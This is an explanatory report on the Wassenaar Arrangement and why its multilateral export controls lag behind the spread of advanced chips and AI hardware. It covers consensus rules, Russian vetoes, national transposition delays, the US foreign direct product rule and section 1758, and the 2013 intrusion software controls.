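# Why Wassenaar export controls lag behind the spread of advanced chips and AI hardware

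## What the Wassenaar Arrangement is and what its lists do

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. It is named after the suburb of The Hague where governments agreed in 1995 to set it up, and it began work in 1996. Its members negotiate a common list for arms and another for dual-use items, and each member controls exports of the listed items under its own law.

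Critics commonly argue that this procedure is too slow for advanced chips and other AI hardware, and that the hardware is on sale around the world by the time members agree what to control. Brockmann and Héau are more cautious in *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter in the 2024 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They write that technology changes so fast that members find it hard to agree on an update before part of it is out of date, and that geopolitical divisions also delay new entries.

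The delay is the time members need to agree on an entry plus the time each government then needs to transpose it, which means writing it into national law so that exporters must have a licence. How much this delay matters depends on diffusion, the spread of the item to users and makers outside the states that want to control it, because a new licence requirement governs future shipments and does not bring back goods already exported. If the number of units abroad doubles every year and a control takes two years to arrive, four times as many units will be abroad when it takes effect as when a member proposed it. The same delay does far less damage if a single company makes the item and sells a few dozen a year.

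### From a list entry to a licence

An export control requires a company to apply for a licence, or official permission, before it sends certain items abroad. Entries on the dual-use list describe these items, often by a technical measure such as speed or precision, and take effect in a country once its government puts them into law. Officials approve or refuse each application. The WTO's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2023), written by the Arrangement's Secretariat, lists the factors they may consider: the destination country, the security situation in its region, the sensitivity of the item, and the end-user's credentials and stated use.

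A listed chip can therefore still go to any destination for which the exporter's government grants a licence. Two members can decide the same kind of application differently without either breaking a rule.

The judgement is fairly simple for arms. The Munitions List has 22 main entries for things designed for military use, such as tanks and combat aircraft, which few civilians want. The dual-use list is much longer, with more than 1,000 items in nine categories. It puts chips and the machines that make them under electronics, and complete computers in their own category. All of these have civilian buyers. A hospital's research group and a weapons laboratory can use the same processor, and an inspector cannot tell from the hardware which one it is for, so officials have to decide based on who the buyer is and how far they believe what the buyer has told them.

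Members have also promised not to "impede bona fide civil transactions" and that the Wassenaar Arrangement will not be directed against any state or group of states. Both promises are in its founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), and both are hard to reconcile with any attempt to hold back another country's computing industry as a whole. A SIPRI paper of June 2026 sets out the traditional distinction between export controls, which apply to all recipients, and trade sanctions, which single out one state or buyer in order to change its behaviour. SIPRI thinks governments have blurred that distinction in recent years, but the Wassenaar lists are still export controls in the traditional sense. They specify items and never destinations, so a listing gives a member that wants to keep AI hardware from one particular country only an opportunity to refuse exports, and only those of its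 own exporters.

The lists have legal force only through national or European law. According to *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the US Commerce Control List covers more than 3,000 items, consisting of those on the Wassenaar dual-use list and others the United States has added on its own. The European Union bases its common dual-use list on the Wassenaar list and the lists of three similar groups, which cover nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology.

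### The powers that ended with CoCom

The Arrangement replaced a stricter body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through CoCom to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union, its allies and China. Its members, never more than 17, were most of the NATO countries plus Japan and Australia. CoCom worked largely in secret and never published its lists.

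Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, writes that CoCom stood apart because each member could veto certain sales by the others. A member that wanted to sell certain highly controlled goods to a communist country had to request an exception, which required every other member's consent. The United States' partners noticed that it requested the most exceptions and also used its veto the most. CoCom also barred undercutting, so if one member had refused to license a product for a particular country, no other member could license it for that country.

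These powers addressed a practical worry that a government could block a sale and lose the money, only for a company in a neighbouring country to supply the buyer anyway. Inside CoCom, each government could see what the others were refusing to sell.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of the allies came to see CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. The members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ended on 31 March 1994. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, they kept using its lists at home while they negotiated a successor, and Russia joined those talks in September 1995. The plenary, the decision-making meeting of all members, first gathered in April 1996 but broke off because the delegates could not reach consensus on every point. They finished in July, with 33 founding members, and the new lists took effect on 1 November.

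Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, each member alone decides whether to allow or refuse an export. No member can veto another's sale, and one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. The rule against undercutting another member's refusal became only a duty to report. A member that licenses a sale must tell the others within 60 days if one of them has refused an essentially identical sale in the past three years. The document requires only this notice, which may arrive after the goods have left, and not the consultation before approval that Casey describes.

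Wassenaar kept other features of CoCom. Neither body rested on a treaty, and members of both had to write the agreed controls into their own law. Both also changed their lists only by consensus, which meant that any member could block a change. CoCom worked under this rule for 44 years, though its members often quarrelled about how much to control. However, Wassenaar needed the consent of 33 states from the start, including Russia, while CoCom needed that of 17 at most, nearly all of them military allies with a common adversary.

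As CSIS observes, the Arrangement is lopsided because any member can block a proposal but none can block another's exports. CoCom governments could veto both sales and changes to the lists. Wassenaar governments kept only the veto over the lists, which Russia has used against new entries.

As early as 2001, the US Senate Banking Committee called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the multilateral regimes, citing its lack of a rule against undercutting. That criticism is fair by CoCom's standard, but Wassenaar's founders had not set out to meet it. John Holum of the State Department told the Senate in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM". The founders' stated aims were to make transfers more open and to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and related technology. They later added the aim of keeping such goods from terrorists.

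### Who belongs, and who makes the chips

The plenary normally meets once a year, in December. Below it, the Experts Group of national technical specialists negotiates the wording of list entries, and the General Working Group handles policy. Licensing and enforcement officers meet separately once a year. A small Secretariat in Vienna supports them. South Korea took the plenary chair for 2026 and the Netherlands kept the chair of the Experts Group, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Both countries have a large stake in the chip trade.

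Nine states have joined the 33 founders, most recently India in 2017. Applicants must show, among other things, that they produce or export arms or industrial equipment and have effective export controls, and every existing member must accept them. Twenty-six of the 42 members are EU states, and Cyprus is the only EU state that is not a member.

This membership looks well suited to controlling chipmaking equipment, the machines that make and test chips. Casey notes that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands produce much of the world's supply, and all three are members. If they agreed on an entry and applied it strictly, a buyer elsewhere would have few other suppliers. But they cannot list anything without the consent of Russia and the other members. The United States has also become less involved. SIPRI calls it a leading member "until recently" and cites reports that in March 2025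 the Commerce Department restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings.

The arrangement's membership is a worse fit for the chips themselves. Taiwan, home to major manufacturers of advanced chips, is not a member, so it has no say in what goes on the lists and has not promised the other governments that it will apply them. China is not a member either. It applied in the 2000s, but the application stalled because members doubted its record on proliferation, and China then became less interested. Israel, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are also not members, so a chip can pass through several important trading centres without entering a member's territory.

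Countries outside the Arrangement can adopt its lists, and some do. Israel has aligned its controls with them, according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*. György Molnár, who heads the Secretariat, calls the lists "a public good" in his *General Debate Statement* (2026) and says the Arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. A listing can therefore apply well beyond the 42 participating states, but each outside government decides whether and when to adopt it.

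### Chips, machines and the problem of other suppliers

An AI chip is a processor, such as a graphics processor, built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Chipmaking equipment includes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, and tools that etch material away or deposit it in thin layers. Controls on chips limit the computing power a country can buy, while controls on equipment limit its ability to make its own chips. Both chips and equipment count as dual-use. In September 2026, the EU added certain advanced computing chips and chipmaking and inspection equipment to its list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

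A state that controls such hardware alone runs into foreign availability, meaning that a buyer can get a comparable item from a supplier outside the controls. Under a formal test in US law, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and administers American dual-use controls, must assess whether the item is in fact available to the country concerned from a source outside the United States, at comparable quality and in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. Production inside the buyer's own country counts. Foreign chips would not meet the test if they were much slower or available only in small numbers.

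Foreign availability weakens a control but does not necessarily make it useless, since a buyer who loses one supplier may have to pay more to the next. It also makes the control more harmful at home, because foreign competitors take the lost sales and customers who no longer trust the supply may build their own. A control may therefore create the suppliers that later defeat it. Casey gives the example of satellites, where the US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that American export controls had directly or indirectly brought about foreign competition in the space industry, though some analysts dispute this.

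The usual remedy is to bring the other suppliers into the control, which is the practical purpose of a common list. While they wait for a common list, American officials can use the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out two routes by which a foreign-made item comes under American regulations. The item can be the direct product of specified technology or software, or it can be made by a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. A chip from a Taiwanese factory that uses American machines can therefore need a US licence on its way to a third country, even if it never enters the United States. Whether it does depends on the type of chip, the destination, the buyer and the use.

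Virtually every manufacturer of advanced chips uses some US technology, Casey writes, so the rule has great reach. Washington can use it to restrict sales by companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan without waiting for their governments to legislate. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce whom Casey quotes, says that some allies "bristle" when American law is applied to their companies, while others welcome it because they share the concern but lack the legal authority or political will to act themselves. But the rule works only while foreign factories depend on American technology, and it gives their owners and customers a reason to look for substitutes.

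## How an item gets onto the list and into national law, and how long it takes

Only a government can propose a change to the Wassenaar lists, but the idea often starts with someone else. A licensing officer may notice that companies keep misreading an entry, or a manufacturer may complain that it needs a licence for something its foreign competitors ship without one. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) reports that proposals to add an item usually come from governments, most often from defence ministries, while proposals to remove one tend to begin with companies. The most common proposals adjust an existing entry.

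Evans writes that a government acting alone can add an item to its national list within days. Adding one to the shared list takes at least a year, partly because so many governments have to agree on the wording and partly because they follow a fixed yearly calendar.

### From a proposal to the December plenary

The proposing government fills in a 13-section form with the current text, the text it wants, and its case under the Arrangement's criteria. It has to address whether the item is a major element in some military capability, whether buyers can get it from countries outside the Arrangement, whether governments could control it in practice, and whether another export control group already does. In 2007, for example, a government proposing a change to the entry on fibre lasers argued that they were light and efficient enough to run on batteries, so someone could build a portable weapon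 that dazzled people hundreds of metres away, or further if they were looking through magnifying sights.

Much of the work of adding an item to the list goes into defining it. The definition has to separate the items that worry defence ministries from the ones that ordinary customers buy, and licensing officers and export clerks in different countries have to read it the same way. Governments therefore consult industry. The US Commerce Department holds regular technical advisory meetings at which companies, academics and non-governmental organisations can suggest changes, and trade associations often do the same job elsewhere. Companies give advice with their own sales in mind, but they also know what they expect to be selling in two years' time, and an entry may take that long to come into force.

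Evans describes a calendar that starts in early March, when governments usually upload their proposals to a secure information system. The other members then have about three months to form a position, and the Secretariat sends them the history of earlier changes to the same part of the list. In June the Experts Group meets for two weeks. It settles the easy proposals quickly, hands the difficult ones to technical working groups, hears counter-proposals, and ends by polling each government on its position on each proposal.

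Over the summer the governments bargain informally, often in pairs, over which technical measure to use and where to set the threshold. The working groups report back to a second round of the Experts Group in the autumn. If nobody objects there, the text goes to the plenary in December for adoption. Members handle roughly 60 proposals in an average year and often spend six weeks discussing them, far more than the other export control groups do.

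If the experts cannot agree by the autumn, they either drop the proposal or carry it over to the next year. Missing one plenary therefore normally delays a proposal by twelve months, even if the remaining disagreement would take only a few weeks to resolve. Evans reports an unspoken rule that a proposal can stay under discussion for three years, after which its sponsor has to withdraw and reformulate it.

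The procedure still produces changes. In December 2025 the plenary updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment, among others. It also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that members no longer considered militarily significant, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The new lists were public the day after the meeting ended, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), a bulletin on trade controls. The 2025 changes were mostly routine maintenance, though, and SIPRI reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions.

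### Turning the agreed text into law

Nothing changes for an exporter until the government puts the new entry into national law. Some countries use the Wassenaar lists as they stand, and Evans says changes apply there instantly. Other governments have to translate the text or fit it into a list with a different structure, and he found this could take almost a year.

In the European Union, the Commission updates the common list through a delegated regulation, a law it adopts under powers granted by an earlier one. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament then have two months to examine it, as Baker McKenzie's *The EU Commission’s delegated Regulation updating Annex I* explains. For the decisions of the 2024 plenary, the Commission adopted its regulation on 8 September 2025, published it on 14 November and brought it into force the next day, according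 to ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. Most of the delay came before the two-month examination, in the nine months between the plenary and the Commission's adoption.

The next round followed almost the same timetable. The Commission announced the update on 14 September 2026 and published it on 19 November, and it took effect on 20 November, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters by the trade software company AEB. Each update includes some entries that not every Wassenaar member has accepted.

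The United Kingdom, which has kept its own list since leaving the EU, is no faster. In October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade told companies to expect the 2025 changes in early December (*Notice to exporters 2026/24*, 2026). The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, to take effect on 1 December, according to an updated notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). The parliamentary stage accounts for only four weeks of the year-long process.

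In the United States, Congress does not need to vote on the changes. BIS writes a rule and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the rule can take effect the same day. BIS often splits a year's decisions into batches and publishes those it considers urgent first. The table counts the months from the members' decision to when the law applied. US dates from 2017 onwards come from the rules in the Federal Register, and EU dates up to 2021 come from the regulations in the EU's Official Journal.

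| Members agreed | Government | Changes covered | Legal effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | EU | all | March 2001 | 3 |
| December 2000 | United States | in three batches | April 2001 to March 2002 | 4 to 15 |
| December 2017 | United States | most | October 2018 | 10 |
| December 2017 | EU | all | December 2018 | 12 |
| December 2018 | United States | five "emerging" technologies | May 2019 | 5 |
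| December 2018 | United States | the rest | September 2020 | 21 |
| December 2018 | EU | all | December 2019 | 12 |
| December 2019 | United States | six "emerging" technologies | October 2020 | 10 |
| December 2019 | United States | the rest | March 2021 | 15 |
| December 2019 | EU | all | December 2020 | 12 |
| December 2021 | United States | four technologies | August and October 2022 | 8 to 10 |
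| December 2021 | EU | all | January 2023 | 13 |
| December 2024 | EU | all | November 2025 | 11 |
| December 2024 | United Kingdom | arms and dual-use updates | December 2025 | 12 |
| December 2025 | EU | all | November 2026 | 11 |
| December 2025 | United Kingdom | all | due December 2026 | 12 |

The British row for 2024 is an inference. The Isle of Man Government's *Amendments to Export Control legislation* (2025) reports that changes agreed through Wassenaar took effect on 16 December 2025. The 2025 plenary had ended only twelve days earlier, so the changes were almost certainly agreed in 2024.

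Since 2017 the EU has taken about a year each time to bring list changes into law. US timing varies much more. BIS brought five of the 2018 entries into force in five months, then took 21 months for the others. Exporters wait just as long when members remove an item. A European company selling the temperature sensors removed in December 2025 would still have needed a licence for them until the following November, even though every member had agreed that they did not matter militarily.

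### What auditors found in 2002

The two rows for December 2000 come from *Nonproliferation* (2002), a study of Wassenaar and the three similar groups by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. GAO auditors read the export regulations of the United States, Japan and the European Union and measured how long each took to incorporate the latest changes. They also interviewed officials from eight foreign governments.

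The EU adopted the Wassenaar changes within three months, and Japan adopted all of them within six. The United States adopted them in three steps: microprocessors and graphics accelerators in April 2001, eight categories of other items in January 2002, and computers in March 2002, 15 months after the plenary. GAO wrote in its summary that some members needed as much as a year, which understates its own figure for the United States.

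Commerce Department officials defended their pace by saying that other governments copied the agreed text word for word, while American regulations also explained the purpose of a change and its effect on exporters. That may well be true, but it does not explain why BIS took four months for the chips and 15 for the computers.

Some members at first had no legal means of applying the dual-use list. Argentina, a founding member that had helped to agree the list, joined the Arrangement in 1996 without any controls on dual-use items. It had still not adopted the list in 1999, and its controls took effect in June 2000, about four years after it joined.

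GAO was concerned that a buyer could exploit these gaps by going to whichever member was slowest to change its law. The State Department replied that it knew of no case of this happening, and that members would review licence applications with the same concerns in mind. GAO answered that none of the four groups systematically tracked when members adopted changes, so the department could not show that the gaps were harmless. GAO had no example of harm either. Reviewing applications would help less than the State Department implied, because an exporter does not normally apply for a licence to sell an item that its government has not yet listed. Many governments have "catch-all" powers to require a licence for an unlisted item, but only if someone knows or suspects that the buyer will misuse it.

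GAO recommended that the groups set guidelines for when members should adopt changes and keep a record of when they did. Its evidence covered two national governments and the EU over a single round of changes, when Wassenaar had 33 members. There seems to be no later survey of the same kind. The more recent rows in the table come from individual laws and cover governments with large, well-staffed export control offices. Smaller members could adopt changes much faster, if they use the Wassenaar lists directly, or much more slowly.

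### How long the whole process takes

If a government submits its proposal in March and the members accept it that December, the international stage takes nine months. The table also includes the delay from missing a plenary and the time needed to write the change into national law.

| Case | Proposal to adoption (months) | Adoption to law (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed in the first year, law follows the list automatically | 9 | 0 | 9 |
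| Agreed in the first year, fastest American rule since 2017 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Agreed in the first year, recent EU practice | 9 | 11 to 13 | 20 to 22 |
| Agreed in the second year, recent EU practice | 21 | 11 to 13 | 32 to 34 |
| Agreed in the third year, recent EU practice | 33 | 11 to 13 | 44 to 46 |

Going by the rules since 2017, the process takes a large exporting economy a little over a year at best, and about 21 months in a typical case without serious disagreement. That fits Evans's account of computer controls in the 1990s, when changes took around two years from proposal to implementation.

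These totals leave out the time before a government submits its proposal in March. Officials have to learn about the product, decide that it matters, consult industry and settle a position among several ministries, and nobody publishes how long that takes. The calendar can add further delay. If a company launches a new chip in April 2026, a government that follows the usual schedule will submit a proposal in March 2027. If nobody objects, members could adopt it in December 2027, and European law would require a licence from about November 2028, 31 months after the launch.

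Experts can partly make up for the delay by anticipating how a technology will advance. Evans writes that they have to consider where it will be when the control takes effect, as well as where it is when they meet. This is not too difficult in some categories, but it is much harder where products advance by a generation every few years. If the experts set a threshold too low, exporters will need licences for ordinary commercial goods by the time it applies, while a threshold set too high will miss the products they were worried about.

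### The entries of December 2021

The same delay can affect items very differently, as four technologies that members listed in December 2021 show. The pandemic prevented the plenary from meeting between 2019 and late 2022, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), but members still agreed on changes.

One of the four was software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor is a switch whose gate controls the current through a channel. The gate covers three sides of the channel in the older FinFET design but surrounds it completely in the newer one, which reduces leakage and lets manufacturers keep shrinking the device. The entry covers software specially designed for such chips that turns a circuit description into a layout a factory can use, or that optimises the circuit's power use or timing.

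Two more were gallium oxide and diamond substrates, on which manufacturers can build electronics that withstand higher voltages and temperatures than silicon electronics do. The fourth was technology for pressure gain combustion, a way of burning fuel in a gas turbine that raises the pressure. It could make engines considerably more efficient, but BIS knew of no engine in production that used it.

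BIS published its rule on 15 August 2022. The materials and the combustion technology needed a licence from that day. BIS delayed the requirement for the design software by 60 days, to 14 October, and asked industry which features distinguished gate-all-around software from ordinary design tools. The EU's version followed in January 2023.

The South Korean manufacturer Samsung announced on 30 June 2022 that it had begun initial production of chips with gate-all-around transistors. This was about six weeks before the American rule appeared and three and a half months before the software entry applied. Design work had started much earlier, and Samsung had given customers a first design kit for the process in May 2019, more than two and a half years before members listed the software.

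These dates are fair evidence for critics of the Arrangement, but weaker evidence than they seem. South Korea is a member, and the new American entry did not require a licence for shipments there. The governments wanted to keep the software from countries such as China, whose most advanced factories were then still making FinFET chips. Even TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, did not begin volume production with gate-all-around transistors until late 2025. Three companies with most of their operations in the United States also dominate the market for advanced design software. They usually rent it to customers for a fixed term and update it often, so a new licence requirement can affect existing customers when they need a renewal or an update, which it cannot do with a processor they have already bought.

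The new entry was public from December 2021, but an ordinary Chinese chip designer could keep buying the software from American suppliers for another ten months, until the control became law. The delay made little difference for pressure gain combustion, because members had listed it when nobody was yet selling an engine that used it.

### Section 1758 and the attempt to act earlier

BIS called these four items "section 1758 technologies", after a provision of the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress was worried that important technologies were leaving the country before any list covered them. Section 1758 therefore requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security and that certain existing controls do not cover. Several departments take part, and they must consider how far other countries have developed the technology,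 how a control would affect American research, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. They must also let the public comment.

Once the government has identified a technology, the Commerce Department must control it, at minimum by requiring a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo such as the one on China. The United States can therefore impose the control first and seek agreement afterwards, which reverses the usual Wassenaar order. The State Department must then propose the technology to the relevant multilateral group. If the group has not listed it within three years, American officials may decide whether security concerns justify keeping the control without the other members. Three years is also the longest a proposal can stay under consideration under the unspoken rule that Evans described, so the other members have that full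 period to consider it before American officials review the control.

The law sets no deadline for identifying a technology, and BIS moved slowly. In November 2018 it asked for comments on 14 broad categories of emerging technology, including artificial intelligence, microprocessors and quantum computing. It did not ask about foundational technologies until August 2020. In 2022 it stopped distinguishing between the two and adopted a single label for both.

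Congress had written a law so that the United States could act before Wassenaar did, but in those first four years BIS mostly used it to carry out decisions that Wassenaar and the other multilateral groups had already made. Of the rules BIS presented as emerging-technology controls, five in 2019, six in 2020 and four in 2022 came from Wassenaar decisions. An exception was a temporary control of January 2020 on software that uses neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. The United States imposed it alone while seeking agreement from other countries.

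The label may at least have sped up transposition. BIS brought the technologies it singled out into force in five to ten months, while the remaining changes from 2018 and 2019 took 21 and 15 months respectively. But BIS picked those items because it thought they were urgent, and a rule on five entries is easier to write than one on dozens. BIS had also put microprocessors ahead of computers in 2001, long before the law existed. A government can therefore transpose an entry within half a year if it cares enough about it, but it is unclear how much section 1758 contributed.

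### The intrusion software case

Defenders of a slow process say that it protects against badly written controls, which can harm legitimate trade and research. The best test of that defence is the set of controls related to "intrusion software" that members added in December 2013. The term means programs that evade a device's defences or monitoring tools to extract or change data or to run outside instructions. Journalists and researchers had found that European companies were selling surveillance tools to governments that used them against dissidents. Britain proposed the controls, and France proposed companion controls on systems for monitoring internet traffic.

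The drafters listed the systems and software used to create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left out intrusion software itself, since listing it would have caught every victim with an infected computer. But their wording still described much of what people do to defend computers. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a small program to demonstrate it and sends the program to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Companies also pay testers to break into their networks with tools much like an attacker's.

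The EU wrote the entries into law at the end of 2014. BIS published a draft rule in May 2015 and invited comments for two months. The draft would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, offered hardly any exceptions, and set a policy of refusing most exports of tools that exploited unknown flaws. It would also have affected conversations within a company, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export. BIS received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences, and security companies warned that engineers would have to wait for permission to tell each other about an attack.

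BIS went back to write a second draft, but in early 2016 the administration concluded that the problem was in the agreed Wassenaar text and that no US rule could fix it. The United States then asked the Arrangement's members to change the text. They did not settle the matter at the December 2016 plenary. A year later, they narrowed the software entry to tools that command and control intrusion software, and exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents.

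Even then, BIS did not publish an interim rule until October 2021. The rule included a new exception that allowed most exports for defensive purposes. BIS postponed its start from January to March 2022, when the American control took effect more than eight years after the original listing and more than four years after members had fixed the text.

The case supports part of the defence. The Commerce Department said in 2002 that other governments copied Wassenaar wording straight into law. If BIS had done that with the 2013 text, American researchers would have had to work under a rule that their own government later found unworkable. The two months of public comment exposed the problem, and the renegotiated text is clearly better.

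But the mistake got through the slow part of the process. Delegates from some 40 governments could have objected to the entry in the Experts Group or at the plenary. Those meetings are closed, and the security researchers who would have noticed the problem mostly learned of the text after its adoption. European governments then took most of a year to transpose it without correcting it, and the flawed version stayed in EU law until December 2018.

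Consulting the right people helped, and it took 60 days. Governments could do this before they submit a proposal in March, or while the Experts Group is working between June and the autumn, without delaying the process. The delay between the corrected text of 2017 and the rule of 2021 is hard to justify as time spent improving the text, because members had already dealt with the main objections.

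Chips should be easier to define than intrusion software because an entry can specify a measured speed or a physical structure. Consultation still seems useful for chips, since BIS had questions for industry about gate-all-around software. It put them in the rule itself and allowed 30 days for answers, so it could take advice on the wording without delaying the other three entries.

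## What the consensus rule does to new listings

Wassenaar's 42 members adopt new listings by consensus, not majority vote. If a government proposes a listing in March, a single objection is enough to keep it off the list in December.

A government may object because it wants to protect an exporter, is still consulting its own ministries, or thinks the wording would cover harmless goods, even if it does not oppose the control itself. The consensus rule also applies when members want to relax or delete an entry, so one government can keep an outdated control on the common list.

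### Refusal, postponement and dilution

If a government opposes controlling an item at all, rewording the proposal will not help. The sponsor can only withdraw it or control the item at home.

If the government dislikes the wording or wants more time, the members can carry the proposal over to the next year, within the three-year limit that Evans described. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* also puts the time needed to list a new technology at up to three years. A government that will never agree can also ask for more time, and the sponsor may need two or three rounds to learn that it won't agree.

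The members can also weaken the entry until nobody objects. Suppose a government proposes to control processors above a speed of 20 units. Forty other members agree, but the last one has a company that sells processors at 35 units and will accept no threshold below 40. A majority vote would set the threshold at 20, but under the consensus rule the members must choose 40 or no entry at all. If the fastest processors double in speed every two years, they reach 40 two years after they reach 20, so the weaker control starts to matter two years later than the original proposal would have, even if the members keep to their timetable.

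Weakening an entry sometimes improves it, as when members corrected a mistake by narrowing the intrusion software controls in 2017. But members keep their drafts confidential, so outsiders cannot compare a proposal with the text the plenary adopted, or tell how much of the difference came from technical corrections and how much from concessions made to win a member's consent.

Members can also compromise on how long an entry lasts. A "validity note" gives the entry an end date, after which it lapses unless members renew it. This lets a hesitant government accept a control on trial. According to Brockmann's SIPRI yearbook chapter on 2022, members had attached such notes to their entries on sub-orbital craft, lawful interception technology and digital investigation tools.

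### The arithmetic of 42 consents

Suppose that each of the 42 members accepts a proposal with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all of them accept is 0.99^42, or about 66%. If each member instead rejects one proposal in fifty, the probability that all accept falls to 43%, so more than half of all proposals would fail. With 17 members, as in CoCom, the same rejection rate would let 71% of proposals pass.

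A postponed proposal is more likely to pass eventually if members can reconsider it. If they made a fresh decision each year for three years, a proposal with a 66% chance of passing in any one year would have a 96% chance of passing by the end of the third. One with a 43% chance each year would have an 81% chance.

But members do not decide independently. Twenty-six of them belong to the EU, share a dual-use list and coordinate their positions. If those 26 always decided as one, a sponsor would need 17 separate consents instead of 42, and the chance at 0.98 would return to 71%. Political conflict has the opposite effect, because a government in a dispute with the others may reject a whole class of proposals. If one member has decided to refuse every entry on quantum computers, the chance of listing them is zero, and waiting three years does not help because the objection stays the same.

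The calculation also treats a proposal's text as fixed, although members spend most of the year changing it to meet objections. It shows that unanimity becomes much harder to reach as a group grows, even among governments that nearly always agree, but not how often proposals fail in practice. Measuring that would require the number of proposals and the number adopted, and the members do not regularly publish either. Brockmann reports that they submitted 105 proposals in 2022, but not how many passed.

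### What members adopted from 2019 to 2025

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 set two members of the Arrangement at war and put most of the others on Ukraine's side. Changes to the lists became less ambitious but did not stop, which suggests that the consensus rule is less fragile than critics think.

The table gives the main changes from each year's round. Members published revised lists in December 2020 and December 2021 even without a plenary, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's website. The 2019 row comes from BIS's October 2020 rule, and the 2021 row combines Brockmann's account of that year with BIS's August 2022 rule. The later rows follow the annual statements by the Arrangement's plenary chairs, including *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) and *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024).

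| Year | New controls | Changes to existing entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Six "emerging" technologies, including software for making extreme ultraviolet lithography masks and technology for finishing wafers for 5-nanometre chips | Many smaller updates |
| 2021 | Software for designing gate-all-around chips; gallium oxide and diamond substrates; pressure gain combustion | Relaxed: high-performance computers, multi-mode lasers, radars common in car anti-collision systems |
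| 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | Updated: high-performance computers, lasers, submunitions and grenades, aircraft ground equipment, satellite navigation jammers, inertial measurement equipment. Confirmed: sub-orbital craft, lawful interception, digital investigation tools |
| 2023 | Equipment for producing certain electronic components | Updated: high-performance electronic equipment. Clarified: sonar, optical sensors, rocket propulsion, encryption, lawful interception |
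| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft (on the arms list); technology for producing metal alloy powders for 3D printing | Clarified: control systems for submersibles, directed energy weapons, substrates for chipmaking |
| 2025 | None named | Updated: lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes, ceramic composites. Removed: certain temperature sensors, underwater vision and light systems |

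The number of new controls falls from at least six in 2019 and four in 2021 to two, one, two and none. These figures are rough, because the chairs give examples rather than full lists, and BIS singled out the items it considered most important. The change in subject matter is clearer. In 2019 the members, including Russia, listed software and technology for the most advanced chip production of the time, and in December 2021 they listed the software for the next type of transistor. Since the invasion, the chairs have announced no new entry on AI chips or quantum computers. The 2023 entry on production equipment comes closest to a new chip control, but the chair did not say which components it covered.

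But Russia did agree to controls on some plainly military items. In December 2022, nine months into the war, it accepted a new control on submarine motors and updated controls on grenades and on equipment for jamming satellite navigation. At that meeting, it also let members make the three earlier entries permanent by removing their validity notes. If renewal needed everyone's consent, as other list decisions do, Russia could have ended those controls by withholding its agreement.

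The other governments kept proposing controls. There were 105 proposals in 2022, compared with roughly 60 in an average year by Evans's earlier estimate, though part of the increase may be a backlog from two years without a plenary. In a 2023 comment for SWP, the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, Chorzempa and von Daniels call the Arrangement "frozen" because of Russia's actions. The word fairly describes the talks on quantum computing and advanced chips, but it was too strong for the Arrangement as a whole even in 2023, since members had just adopted new controls.

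Russia has also caused trouble over appointments and public statements in the groups it belongs to. In the missile and nuclear groups, members could not agree on a public statement in 2022 or 2023, and Brockmann and Héau write that Russia seemed willing to accept only a few countries as chairs. Brazil ended up chairing both groups at once. The Wassenaar chair issues the annual statement in his or her own name, so members do not have to agree on it, which makes the Arrangement look more harmonious from the outside. Members have still agreed on a plenary chair every year. Italy, Japan and South Korea took the post for 2024, 2025 and 2026, and although all three had imposed sanctions on Russia, it did not block their appointments, as it could have done if it were determined to paralyse the Arrangement.

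The members were due to hold their 30th-anniversary plenary in Vienna in December 2026. They had published no outcome by 5 December.

### What is known about the vetoes

The Arrangement's founding document makes discussions among members confidential, and no public minutes show who objected to what. Nearly everything known about the vetoes therefore comes from governments with an interest in the matter or from researchers who have spoken to them.

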